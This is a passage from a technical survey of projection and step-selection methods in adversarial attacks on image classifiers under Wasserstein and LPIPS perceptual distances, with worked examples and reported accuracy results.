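An attack on the six-pixel row (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1) might move the 0.5 one pixel to the left, giving (1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). This moves a fifth of the total brightness by one pixel, so the distance is 0.2. Clipping then gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The last pixel now holds 50% of the total brightness instead of 40%, as if a tenth of the total had moved there from the first pixel, and the distance from the original row rises to 0.5.

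The weak projection in Wong and colleagues' attack often left more than half the budget unused, so clipping rarely pushed images out of the ball and the error stayed hidden. When Hu and colleagues tried stronger attacks that reached the boundary, clipping put the images over budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases.

### Constrained Sinkhorn

Hu and colleagues' remedy was to build the pixel limit into projected Sinkhorn. In a normalised image, a white pixel has the value r, which is 1 divided by the original's total brightness. The projection gains the constraint zⱼ ≤ r for every pixel, along with a multiplier φⱼ ≥ 0 for each. The formula for the projected pixel becomes

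zⱼ = wⱼ − γ(βⱼ + φⱼ),

where γ is again the weight of the entropy term.

Only the column update changes. The algorithm first assumes that pixel j ends up exactly white. Its column total is then known to be r, so an ordinary Sinkhorn rescaling gives

βⱼ = log r − log sⱼ and φⱼ = (wⱼ − r)/γ − βⱼ,

with sⱼ the column sum before scaling. If φⱼ comes out negative, the pixel doesn't need the limit. The algorithm then sets φⱼ to zero and uses the Lambert W update from before.

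In the earlier two-pixel example, projected Sinkhorn settled at (0.336, 0.664). With a white level of 0.6, the constrained version moves the excess back to the left pixel and gives (0.4, 0.6), which keeps the total at 1. Because the entropy term remains, the result is feasible but not the nearest point.

The extra constraint slows convergence. Attacking the MNIST test set on one P100 graphics card took 34 minutes with the original projection and 78 minutes with the constrained one. Hu and colleagues reduced the 78 minutes to 38 by starting each projection from the previous attack step's multipliers, since the image changes little between steps. During adversarial training they also loosened the stopping rule, accepting errors of up to 0.1 in both the transport cost and the normalised total.

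### Correcting the image once, at the end

Wu and colleagues had the same problem with dual projection. On a batch of 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5, the brightest pixel reached 4.1 times the value of white, and in the worst image almost 16% of the brightness was above the limit.

Their correction adds a capacity limit to the projection of the transport plan, so that no pixel can receive more than 1 in total. Each pixel gets a multiplier μⱼ, in addition to the multiplier λ for the transport budget. For fixed multipliers, the solution is still a simplex projection of each row, now applied to Gᵢⱼ − λCᵢⱼ − μⱼ. The algorithm alternates between bisection on λ and 10 to 20 steps of gradient ascent on the μⱼ. Getting the pixels within range to about three decimal places takes a few hundred alternations, which is too slow for every attack step, so Wu and colleagues run the algorithm once,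 on the finished plan.

The correction weakened the attack most on MNIST, where many pixels are already white. The table gives accuracy under the dual-projection attack.

| Images | Radius | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 42.6% | 63.4% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.2% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| ImageNet (100 images) | 0.001 | 0% | 9% |

The lower figures include images that no valid attack could produce. The higher ones include only valid images, but the attack computed its perturbations without taking the pixel range into account. The network's true accuracy in the valid ball at radius 0.1 is therefore at most 63.4%, and an attack that stayed within the range throughout might reduce it further. A constrained Sinkhorn attack does stay within the range, but its projection is less accurate. Neither group compared the two approaches.

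A late correction can also fail badly. Wu and colleagues applied it to their Frank-Wolfe attack on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. The network's accuracy fell from 0.8% at a radius of 0.1 to zero at 0.5 before the correction, but rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the radius grew after it. Every valid image at the smaller radius is also valid at the larger one, so the corrected attack must have been missing errors. Dual projection with the same correction kept accuracy at about 1% or below throughout.

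## Projection under a learned perceptual distance

A ball defined by a neural network may not be convex, unlike the Wasserstein ball. The best-studied example uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018 after finding that differences in a network's internal activations correlate with human judgements of similarity. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used LPIPS as a threat model and tried two ways of projecting onto its ball.

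### From activations to a distance

Each layer l of a convolutional network turns an image x into a grid of positions, w_l wide and h_l high, with a list of numbers at every position, one per channel. LPIPS divides each list by its Euclidean length, which gives the normalised activations ĝ_l(x). It then divides each layer by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins the layers into one long vector:

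φ(x) = (ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_Lh_L)).

The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their vectors:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Laidlaw and colleagues take the activations after the first five ReLU units when using AlexNet, and the outputs of four blocks of layers when using ResNet-50.

The standard version of LPIPS differs in two ways, as the formula in *GreedyPixel* (2025) shows. It multiplies the differences by weights learned from human judgements, and it doesn't take a square root after squaring them. A budget of 0.5 in the formula above therefore corresponds to 0.25 in squared units, even before the weights are applied, so a budget from one paper can't be reused directly in another.

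*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an LPIPS of 0.006 for resaving an image as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 averaged 0.067, close to the crop. But attacks with the same L-infinity budget can have very different LPIPS values. In *VeilLens* (2026), the LPIPS of two attacks limited to 8/255 differed by a factor of 7.7 because one changed 99.3% of the pixels and the other 61.3%.

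### A ball with a bend in it

The LPIPS ball is a Euclidean ball in activation space. The attacker has to project onto the corresponding set of images, which can have almost any shape because φ is non-linear.

A small example has an input of two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂), with the original at (0, 0). Let the features be φ(z) = (z₁, z₂ − z₁²), so that

d(z) = √(z₁² + (z₂ − z₁²)²).

With a budget of 2, the points (−2, 4) and (2, 4) both lie on the sphere. Their midpoint, (0, 4), is at distance 4, twice the budget. The ball is shaped like a banana, and (0, 4) lies inside the bend. This midpoint has two nearest points in the ball, at about (−1.32, 3.25) and (1.32, 3.25).

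An attack can't simply project in activation space, where the ball is round, and then convert the result back into an image, because most activation vectors don't belong to any image. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), LPIPS with AlexNet turns a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, which has 12,288 values, into a vector of 31,872 coordinates. Shortening the difference between two such vectors generally gives a vector that no image produces.

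The same difficulties arise with DreamSim, a newer distance fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note that DreamSim balls are non-convex and that projection onto them is approximate and usually slow. They add that the distance doesn't grow in proportion to the perturbation, so it must be evaluated again each time a perturbation is rescaled.

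### Which network measures the distance

A perceptual attack involves the classifier under attack and the network that supplies φ. Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack self-bounded if these are the same network and externally bounded if they are different.

A self-bounded attack saves some computation because it needs no second network, but each classifier then defines its own ball. If a classifier's activations react strongly to tiny changes in the pixels, few images fall within the attack's budget, and the classifier may look robust for that reason alone. The ball also changes during self-bounded adversarial training, since every update to the weights changes φ.

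Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet as the common distance measure in their main evaluations because, among the networks they compared, its distances agreed best with people's judgements of which attacks were visible.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) point out that LPIPS, being computed by a neural network, is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples. An attacker who optimises against the distance from an external network such as AlexNet may find images that are close to the original under that distance but look different to people. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses PGD to test perceptual distances for this kind of failure. The attack makes a small Lp change to a reference image so that the wrong one of two candidate images has the smaller perceptual distance to it.

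### Bisection toward the original

Radial projection still works under LPIPS, but it requires a search for the right scale. Let x be the original input, w the point reached by the gradient step, and α a number between 0 and 1. The goal is to find a value of α at which the LPIPS distance between x and x + α(w − x) is exactly ε. Such a value exists because the distance is continuous, is zero at α = 0 and exceeds ε at α = 1.

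Bisection can find it, as with λ, by halving the interval from 0 to 1 at each trial. Here each trial requires only a distance evaluation and no gradients.

In the banana example, suppose the budget is 2 and a step lands at w = (1, 4), which is 3.162 from the original.

| Trial | α | Distance | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.820 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.550 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
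| 3 | 0.625 | 2.200 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 2.014 | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| 10 | 0.5576 | 1.999 | 0.5576 to 0.5586 |

The result is about (0.558, 2.230).

Laidlaw and colleagues run ten trials and return the last midpoint. Here that point happens to be within budget, but four trials would have returned a point over budget, at distance 2.014. Ten trials limit the excess to less than a thousandth of the segment's length, but even that can fail a strict check. Returning the lower end of the interval avoids the problem without extra computation, because that point is either the original or one that the search has already found to be within budget.

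The guarantee holds even if the distance rises and falls along the segment, but the search may then remove far more of the perturbation than necessary. In the same example, the budget now increases to 4 and the step lands at (5, 20).

| α | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3.66 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 7.07 |

The segment leaves the ball, enters it again and leaves it for the last time at α = 0.8. The first midpoint is outside the ball, so bisection discards the upper half of the segment, including the second stretch inside the ball. It ends at α ≈ 0.29 and keeps 29% of the perturbation instead of 80%. An attack can reduce this risk by testing a few evenly spaced points, starting from w, until it finds one inside the ball, then bisecting between that point and the one tested just before it.

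### Newton's method

The alternative moves in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. If n is the gradient of the distance at the current point z, each step is

z → z − (d(z) − ε + s) · n/‖n‖₂².

If the distance were linear, this step would reduce it to exactly ε − s. The small constant s, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 0.01, puts the target slightly inside the ball. Without s, the points can approach the boundary from outside and never reach it. The method stops at the first point whose distance is at most ε.

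At (1, 4) the gradient is (−1.58, 0.95), with a squared length of 3.4, and the excess distance is 1.162.

| Steps taken | Point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | 3.162 |
| 1 | (1.545, 3.673) | 2.010 |
| 2 | (1.558, 3.666) | 1.990 |

Newton's method moves the point by 0.650, compared with 1.82 for bisection. The true nearest point, about (1.57, 3.70), is 0.642 away, so Newton's method gives close to an exact projection.

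On real images, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the method usually needs two or three steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the original image needs a single forward pass at the start. Bisection takes 11 forward passes. By their count, that is over half of the 20 forward passes in each iteration of an externally bounded attack, even though the iteration also includes a compute-intensive approximation to the steepest step under LPIPS.

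Newton's method has no guarantees on a non-convex ball. From (0, 4), with a budget of 2, it moves straight down to (0, 1.99) and misses both nearest points. From (5, 20), with a budget of 4, the first three steps give distances of 4.76, 4.47 and 6.52 as the point jumps back and forth across the bend. The published pseudocode doesn't limit the number of steps, so an implementation should add a limit and fall back on bisection when it is reached.

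The projected image must also stay within the valid pixel range. Bisection ensures this if w is a valid image, because every point between w and the original is then valid too. Newton's method can leave the range, and clipping its result may push the LPIPS distance above the limit again. A short bisection after the clip, returning the lower end of the final interval, satisfies both constraints.

### The comparison on ImageNet-100

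Laidlaw and colleagues tested both projections on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 that they had adversarially trained with perceptual attacks. Perceptual PGD projects after every step, whereas their Lagrangian attack penalises images for exceeding the budget and projects only once, at the end, if the image is still outside the ball. The table gives the network's adversarial accuracy.

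| Attack | Network that measures distance | Budget | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | AlexNet | 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| Perceptual PGD | The attacked network | 0.25 | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Lagrangian attack | AlexNet | 0.5 | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Lagrangian attack | The attacked network | 0.25 | 39.6% | 53.8% |

The budgets differ because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large as ResNet-50's.

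In the first row, changing the projection alone lowers the measured accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. Testing with bisection alone would therefore overestimate the network's robustness by at least that much. Even 28.7% is far too high, since the Lagrangian attack lowered accuracy to 2.4% within the same ball.

Liang and colleagues found a similar result in 2022 on another perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network. They used an AlexNet budget of 0.5 and a loss based on the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. Perceptual PGD succeeded within this budget on 38.5% of images, the Lagrangian attack on 97.0%, and their own general-purpose solver on 100%.

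In their appendix, Laidlaw and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which projection produced their main results. They write in its introduction that they used Newton's method throughout the paper, but they later write the same about bisection. In the instructions for their released code, *perceptual advex*, the command for the CIFAR-10 results selects Newton's method, while the command for ImageNet-100 leaves the choice to the software's default. The scores suggest that they used Newton's method for ImageNet-100 too. In the main results, the network trained with self-bounded attacks has accuracies of 29.2% under Perceptual PGD and 2.4% under the Lagrangian attack, which fit the Newton column and not the bisection column. It would be safer to set the projection explicitly when repeating these tests.

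Projection also affects the results of adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a faster version of the Lagrangian attack that leaves out the final projection, so some training examples exceeded the budget. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 21.9% of test images correctly under all four of their attacks (L-infinity, L2, spatial and colour). Adding the projection reduced this to 5.8%. Training without projection at a budget of 0.4 instead of 0.5 gave a similar 4.9%, which supports their explanation that skipping the projection had effectively enlarged the budget.

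### What might explain the reversal

Newton's method gives a stronger attack than bisection when the distance is computed with AlexNet, but a weaker one when it is computed with the attacked network. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain why, and they tested only one network, so the pattern may not hold for others.

The Lagrangian attack projects at most once, so the reversal can't depend entirely on how steps and projections interact over many iterations. Both projections leave an image unchanged if it is already within budget, so the 14.2-point gap in the Lagrangian rows implies that at least roughly that share of test images were still over budget when the optimisation ended, apart from any differences due to the random starting noise. Many of these images were still misclassified after projection by bisection but not after projection by Newton's method.

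One candidate is the angle between the loss gradient and the distance gradient. The banana example shows the effect of this angle for two losses, again with a starting point of (1, 4) and a budget of 2.

| Loss | Before projection | After bisection | After Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ | 5 | 2.79 | 5.22 |
| 3z₂ − 5z₁ | 7 | 3.90 | 3.21 |

When the loss is z₁ + z₂, it rises in a quite different direction from the distance, so Newton's method can reduce the distance without lowering the loss. If the loss is instead 3z₂ − 5z₁, its gradient is parallel to that of the distance at (1, 4), and Newton's method lowers the loss more than bisection does. In a self-bounded attack, the same activations determine both the loss and the distance, so their gradients may be more closely aligned than when the distance is computed with AlexNet.

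But aligned gradients alone would only cancel the advantage of Newton's method. When the gradients are parallel and the correction is small, any two moves that reduce the distance equally also lower the loss about equally. For Newton's method to do worse, the curvature of the distance must also matter.

Curvature can make Newton's method overshoot the boundary and land deep inside the ball. Suppose the distance grows as the square root of the change t. At t = 4 the distance is 2, and with a budget of 1 the boundary is at t = 1. The slope at t = 4 is only 0.25, so Newton's method moves by about 4, almost back to the original, and stops there because that point is within budget. LPIPS also levels off for large changes, since two unit-length vectors of non-negative activations can be at most √2 apart. Bisection doesn't rely on the slope, so it finds the boundary.

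Both explanations are conjectures. Recording each image's distance and loss before and after the projection would test them. Until someone does this, it is sensible to run the attack with each projection and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail on it.

### Moving along the sphere

Another approach moves along the ball's boundary to avoid repeatedly leaving the ball. Years before anyone applied LPIPS to attacks, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) used this approach in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* to compare two measures of image quality, the mean squared error and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

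The procedure adds random noise to a reference image, which sets a starting value for both quality measures. It then changes the noisy image to make one measure as high as possible, and separately as low as possible, while holding the other constant. If people can easily see a difference in quality between these two images, the measure held constant fails to capture that difference.

An attack can use the same idea by holding the distance constant and raising the classifier's loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss and n the gradient of the distance. Removing the part of g that points along n leaves a direction tangent to the sphere:

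t = g − (g·n/‖n‖₂²) · n.

Because the sphere is curved, a step along t changes the distance slightly, so a small correction along n has to follow.

In the banana example, the attack starts from (0, 2), on the sphere of radius 2, and the loss is z₁. The tangent direction is (1, 0). A step of 0.5 leads to (0.5, 2), at distance 1.82, because the sphere bends upwards there. One Newton correction, without the constant s, moves the point outwards to (0.41, 2.12), at distance 1.997. The loss has risen from 0 to 0.41 with almost no change in distance. An ordinary projection would have left (0.5, 2) unchanged, since it is within budget, and the next step could have used the remaining distance. The tangent step helps mainly because it stays near the boundary, which keeps the correction small and makes a linear approximation of the distance more accurate.

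The search can still stop at a local optimum. Wang and Simoncelli point out that failing to find a visible difference may therefore be weak evidence that none exists, as with a failed adversarial attack. A tangent attack also can't use points inside the ball, so it should check for errors on the way to the boundary.

### Perceptual limits in recent attacks

Several newer attacks account for perceptual distance without projecting onto its ball. *DASH* (2025) uses SSIM as its constraint and reports similar results with LPIPS. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors, clips its perturbations to an L-infinity budget but uses a penalty for its minimum SSIM, citing SSIM's non-linearity. Non-linearity rules out a projection formula, but bisection between the perturbed image and the original would still enforce the SSIM minimum. The original has a perfect SSIM score, and every point on the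 segment between the two images stays within the L-infinity budget. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had already offered penalties as an option for LPIPS.

Other work measures LPIPS only after an attack has finished. In Shirian and colleagues' capped L1 attacks, a per-pixel cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS of L1-APGD's images by about 68% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Such a cap can therefore lower perceptual distance as a side effect, but it doesn't guarantee that images stay within a given LPIPS budget.

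Muthukumar and colleagues instead designed a distance whose ball is easy to project onto. For an image x, they take up to 50 representative training images from every other class. Each of these defines an unsafe direction u, pointing from x to that image. The size of a perturbation δ is the largest value of

max(δ·u, 0) / (β × distance from x to that image),

over all the unsafe directions, with β = ½. A perturbation therefore counts as large if it moves the image a long way toward another class.

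Each unsafe direction limits δ to one side of a flat boundary, so the ball is convex. It can have nearly 50,000 such boundaries for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The measure grows in proportion to δ, so the radial projection takes only one division. Muthukumar and colleagues provide a slower iterative method for the exact projection.

These conveniences arise because the distance measures how far a perturbation moves in unsafe directions, not how visible it is. A perturbation that points away from all the unsafe directions has size zero. The ball therefore contains strong noise and blur that leave the subject recognisable. Muthukumar and colleagues intended this, but it means the distance can't replace LPIPS in a test of changes that people are meant not to notice.

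## Choosing the step before the projection

An attack's strength also depends on the direction and length of the gradient step, which determines the point to be projected. Maini and colleagues note that for an Lp ball, attackers usually take the steepest step in the norm that defines the ball. For other balls, the steepest step can be hard to compute, and some attacks use a step designed for a different distance.

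### Steepest ascent in three norms

Let g be the gradient of the loss and v the step. Steepest ascent solves

maximise g·v subject to ‖v‖ ≤ α.

For L-infinity and L2, the solutions are the usual steps α·sign(g) and α·g/‖g‖₂. L-infinity limits each entry of v separately, so each entry vᵢ should have size α and the same sign as gᵢ. L2 limits only the length of v, so v should have length α and point along g.

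A quadratic norm has the form √(vᵀMv), where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The Mahalanobis distance is an example, with M = Σ⁻¹. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, Mv must be a multiple of g at the best step. Solving for v and scaling it to size α gives

v = α·M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Suppose g = (3, 4), α = 1 and the norm is √(v₁² + (2.5v₂)²), which counts a change to the second coordinate 2.5 times as heavily as an equal change to the first. Then M⁻¹g = (3, 0.64) and √(gᵀM⁻¹g) = 3.4.

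| Norm used for the step | Step | Rise in the loss | Rise per unit of the quadratic norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (1, 1) | 7 | 2.60 |
| L2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 2.39 |
| Quadratic | (0.88, 0.19) | 3.4 | 3.40 |

The rises in the third column aren't comparable, because a step of size 1 in one norm may be much larger than a step of size 1 in another. The last column puts them on the same scale. If the budget is measured in the quadratic norm, the L-infinity and L2 steps waste part of it on the second coordinate.

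A change of variables can also give the steepest step. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses one when the perturbation's largest Fourier coefficient is limited, which bounds the strength of each spatial frequency. The method transforms the gradient into Fourier coefficients, finds the steepest step there and transforms that step back into pixels.

The steepest step also depends on the pixel range. Under L1 alone, it changes a single pixel value. Croce and Hein showed that this no longer holds when every value must stay between 0 and 1. The best perturbation then moves values all the way to 0 or 1, largest gradient first, until the budget runs out. With a budget of 12 and original values spread evenly over the range, it changes more than 24 values on average.

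### Steps that the projection undoes

If an attack steps along the loss gradient g and projects exactly onto a convex ball, it stops only where no small move within the ball would increase the loss to first order. Steps along sign(g) have this property on an L-infinity ball but not on most others. On those others, the attack stops wherever sign(g) points straight out of the ball, even if g doesn't.

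For example, suppose an attack maximizes the loss 10x₁ + x₂ over the L2 ball of radius 1. Every sign step adds the same amount to both coordinates, so an attack that uses sign steps ends at (0.71, 0.71), where the loss is 7.78. An attack that follows the gradient reaches (0.995, 0.100), where the loss is 10.05.

Projecting onto a transport ball can cancel a sign step completely, because every image in the ball has the same total brightness. For example, if a three-pixel image is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the gradient is (3, 2, 1), a sign step of 0.1 brightens every pixel by 0.1. The nearest image with the original total is the original image, so the projection undoes the step.

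A gradient step with the same largest change adds (0.1, 0.067, 0.033) to the three pixels. The projection subtracts the average, 0.067, from each pixel and leaves a change of (0.033, 0, −0.033). If the transport budget allows this change, the attack moves brightness from the third pixel to the first and raises the loss.

Real gradients usually have mixed signs, so the cancellation is rarely complete. But a sign step changes pixels with tiny gradients as much as pixels with large ones, and the projection then has to fit all those changes within a small budget.

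### How better steps broke a Wasserstein defence

Wong and colleagues used sign steps in their Wasserstein attack. In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested two changes to those steps on Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. They first increased the step size to 0.06, so one step could change a pixel by up to 6% of the image's total brightness. They then replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry matched the sign step. No pixel therefore changed more than it could under the sign step, so any improvement from the second change must come from the step's direction.

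The table gives accuracy in per cent. Hu and colleagues multiply each radius by the number of pixels, so a scaled radius of 50 corresponds to an original radius of about 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on MNIST.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 50 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 500 | MNIST, 50 | MNIST, 100 | MNIST, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 80 | 100 | 94 | 83 |
| Larger steps | 70 | 55 | 1 | 94 | 88 | 12 |
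| Larger steps along the gradient | 35 | 20 | 1 | 68 | 39 | 1 |

At a scaled radius of 50 on CIFAR-10, larger steps lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the new direction lowered it by another 35. At a radius of 500, larger steps alone were enough. Hu and colleagues didn't test the new direction with the original small steps. That combination would probably have stalled because the smoothed projection pulls toward the centre.

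The defence had appeared to keep CIFAR-10 accuracy at 76% at a radius of 0.1. Under the new attack, accuracy was 20% at roughly the same radius. The radii don't match exactly because Hu and colleagues add up the distances of the three colour channels. The MNIST figure of 100% is higher than the network's accuracy of about 97% on the full, unaltered test set, so these tests probably used a subset of the images.

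The step direction matters because it affects how much change the projection has to remove. If every gradient entry is non-zero, a sign step of 0.06 on a 784-pixel MNIST image makes changes that add up to about 47 times the image's total brightness, and the projection has to remove nearly all of them. A gradient step with the same largest entry makes a much smaller total change when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

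The new steps also reduced the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network from 0.460 to 0.135, with the same constrained projection and no increase in running time.

Increasing the step size beyond 0.04 brought little benefit. On an MNIST network that Hu and colleagues had trained against their own attack, accuracy at a scaled radius of 400 was 49% with steps of 0.02, 42% with 0.04 and 41% with either 0.06 or 0.08. The running time rose from 1.8 hours with steps of 0.02 to 3.0 hours with 0.08, and steps above 0.08 caused numerical errors. For small radii, Hu and colleagues capped the step at half the radius.

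The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy stayed at 43% or 44% with steps of up to 0.06 while the scaled radius rose from 200 to 1,600. This may mean that the attack had stopped using the larger radius.

### The steepest step under LPIPS

Perceptual PGD, the attack by Laidlaw and colleagues, approximates the steepest step in LPIPS itself. It looks for the change v that raises the loss most while moving the normalised activations φ by at most η. Near the current image x′,

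φ(x′ + v) ≈ φ(x′) + Jv,

where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel value. With the loss also replaced by its linear approximation, the problem becomes

maximise g·v subject to ‖Jv‖₂ ≤ η.

This limit is a quadratic norm with M = JᵀJ, so the solution is

v = η·(JᵀJ)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g).

The banana-shaped ball, whose features are (z₁, z₂ − z₁²), shows the benefit. At any point with z₁ = 1, J has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1), and JᵀJ has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1). If the loss is z₁, the gradient is (1, 0), but the steepest step points along (1, 2) and follows the bend. With η = 0.1, this step is (0.1, 0.2) and raises the loss by 0.1. A plain gradient step of the same size in feature space raises the loss by only 0.045.

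For a 224 × 224 colour image, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, which is too many to invert. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the conjugate gradient method to solve JᵀJd = g for a direction d. This method never needs the matrix itself, only its product with a series of vectors p. Each product takes two passes through the network:

1. A forward pass gives Jp ≈ (φ(x′ + hp) − φ(x′))/h, with h = 0.001.
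2. A backward pass computes the gradient of φ(x′ + u)·(Jp) with respect to u at u = 0, holding Jp constant. The result is JᵀJp.

The first iteration starts from zero and searches along g, and each later one adds a new direction. In the banana example, the first iteration gives d = (0.2, 0), which is still along the plain gradient, and the second gives the exact answer, (1, 2). For an image, reaching the exact answer could take as many iterations as there are pixel values. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five, so their step is a compromise between the plain gradient and the steepest direction.

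Stopping the conjugate gradient method early may also keep the step from becoming too large. If some change to the image left every activation the same, the linearised problem would allow an infinitely large step in that direction. It also allows very large steps in directions that barely affect the activations, and the conjugate gradient method tends to reach those directions last.

The attack then estimates m ≈ ‖Jd‖₂ with one more forward pass and updates the image:

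x′ ← x′ + (η/m)·d.

The published pseudocode leaves out the "x′ +", so as written it would replace the image with the step. The accompanying text correctly describes adding the step to the image.

The table counts the passes per iteration, with five conjugate-gradient iterations and ten bisection trials.

| Computation | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 1 | 1 |
| Perceptual step, distance from the attacked network | 8 | 7 |
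| Perceptual step, distance from AlexNet | 9 | 7 |
| Perceptual step with AlexNet, plus bisection | 20 | 7 |

Laidlaw and colleagues report a higher total for backward passes, apparently because they include the bisection trials, which need no gradients. When AlexNet measures the distance, only one forward and one backward pass go through the attacked classifier.

It isn't clear how much the perceptual step adds to the attack's strength. With AlexNet, the Lagrangian attack was far stronger than Perceptual PGD even though it steps along the plain gradient of its penalised loss, but the two attacks also enforce the budget differently. A better test would run Perceptual PGD with each kind of step and the same projection.

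### How long the step should be

Gradients vary in size between images, so most attacks rescale them before choosing a step size, as Wu and colleagues did in their Wasserstein attack.

The Lagrangian attack instead chooses a length in LPIPS. It scales the gradient to a vector ĝ of Euclidean length 1, makes a small trial move and measures how quickly the distance grows:

m = d(x′, x′ + hĝ)/h, with h = 0.1.

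A step of (η/m)·ĝ has an LPIPS size of about η. This corrects the step's length but not its direction, and it needs only one extra distance evaluation. The estimate becomes less reliable as η grows, because it assumes the distance rises linearly with step length.

Steps usually need to shrink as the attack approaches a maximum. Sign steps don't shrink by themselves, because they move every pixel with a non-zero gradient by α, however small the gradient. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that this can prevent convergence even on convex problems. The paper's method replaces the sign with a matrix built from the accumulated gradients, as in the optimisation method AdaGrad. The resulting step is the steepest in a quadratic norm that changes during the attack.

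A fixed decay schedule is a simpler remedy. The Lagrangian attack reduces η exponentially from ε to ε/10. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the decay from the faster version they used for adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under all four of their test attacks fell from 21.9% to 17.2%. But its accuracy against L2 attacks alone rose from 34.9% to 43.3%, so decay didn't help against every kind of attack.

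*SORA* (2026) derives a step size for any chosen direction, such as the gradient or its sign. It applies the result to fast adversarial training under Lp norms.

### Auto-PGD and whether it carries over

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size according to the attack's progress. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start with a step of 2ε and check progress at fixed points, which for a 100-iteration attack fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step if either condition holds:

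- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't reduce the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step, the attack restarts from the best point it has found. It also uses momentum, which combines three quarters of the new move with one quarter of the previous one.

In 2020, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained against L-infinity attacks. With the standard cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. It lowered the networks' average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Because this difference was small, Auto-PGD's main advantage was that it didn't need tuning.

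Later results are less favourable to Auto-PGD. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that fixed sign steps of ε/4 gave lower accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR networks. On one of them, accuracy was 62.0% with fixed steps and 69.4% with Auto-PGD. That gap is much larger than the average difference reported in 2020, so the setup may have contributed to it.

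Doldo and colleagues also noticed that an attack using sign steps of a fixed size often returns to exactly the same point on the boundary of the L-infinity ball. From then on the attack repeats itself, so it can stop without changing the result. Stopping early saved up to 96% of the iterations. This saving is less likely with gradient steps, because their length varies continuously and the attack rarely returns to the same point.

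Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack, the ensemble that contains Auto-PGD, is still the basis for a leading ranking of robust models. Their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on most of 13 defences, but they too cover only Lp norms (L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity). An attacker using another distance has to adapt an existing scheme.

Croce and Hein wrote Auto-PGD for any feasible set that has a projection. Its checkpoints, halving rule and restarts depend only on the loss, so they carry over unchanged. The initial step of 2ε does not, because it only makes sense if the step and the budget have the same units. A Wasserstein budget is in units of brightness times distance, while a step is in units of brightness.

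Momentum also doubles the number of projections, since the attack projects once after the gradient step and again after adding momentum. The extra projection adds little work for L-infinity, but an LPIPS bisection would need as many as 22 forward passes per iteration instead of 11, or slightly fewer if the attack stores the original image's activations.

An inaccurate projection could make the halving rule counterproductive. If the projection cancels small steps, the loss stops rising and the attack halves the step, which makes the stall worse. Keeping the best point preserves earlier progress but doesn't get the attack moving again.

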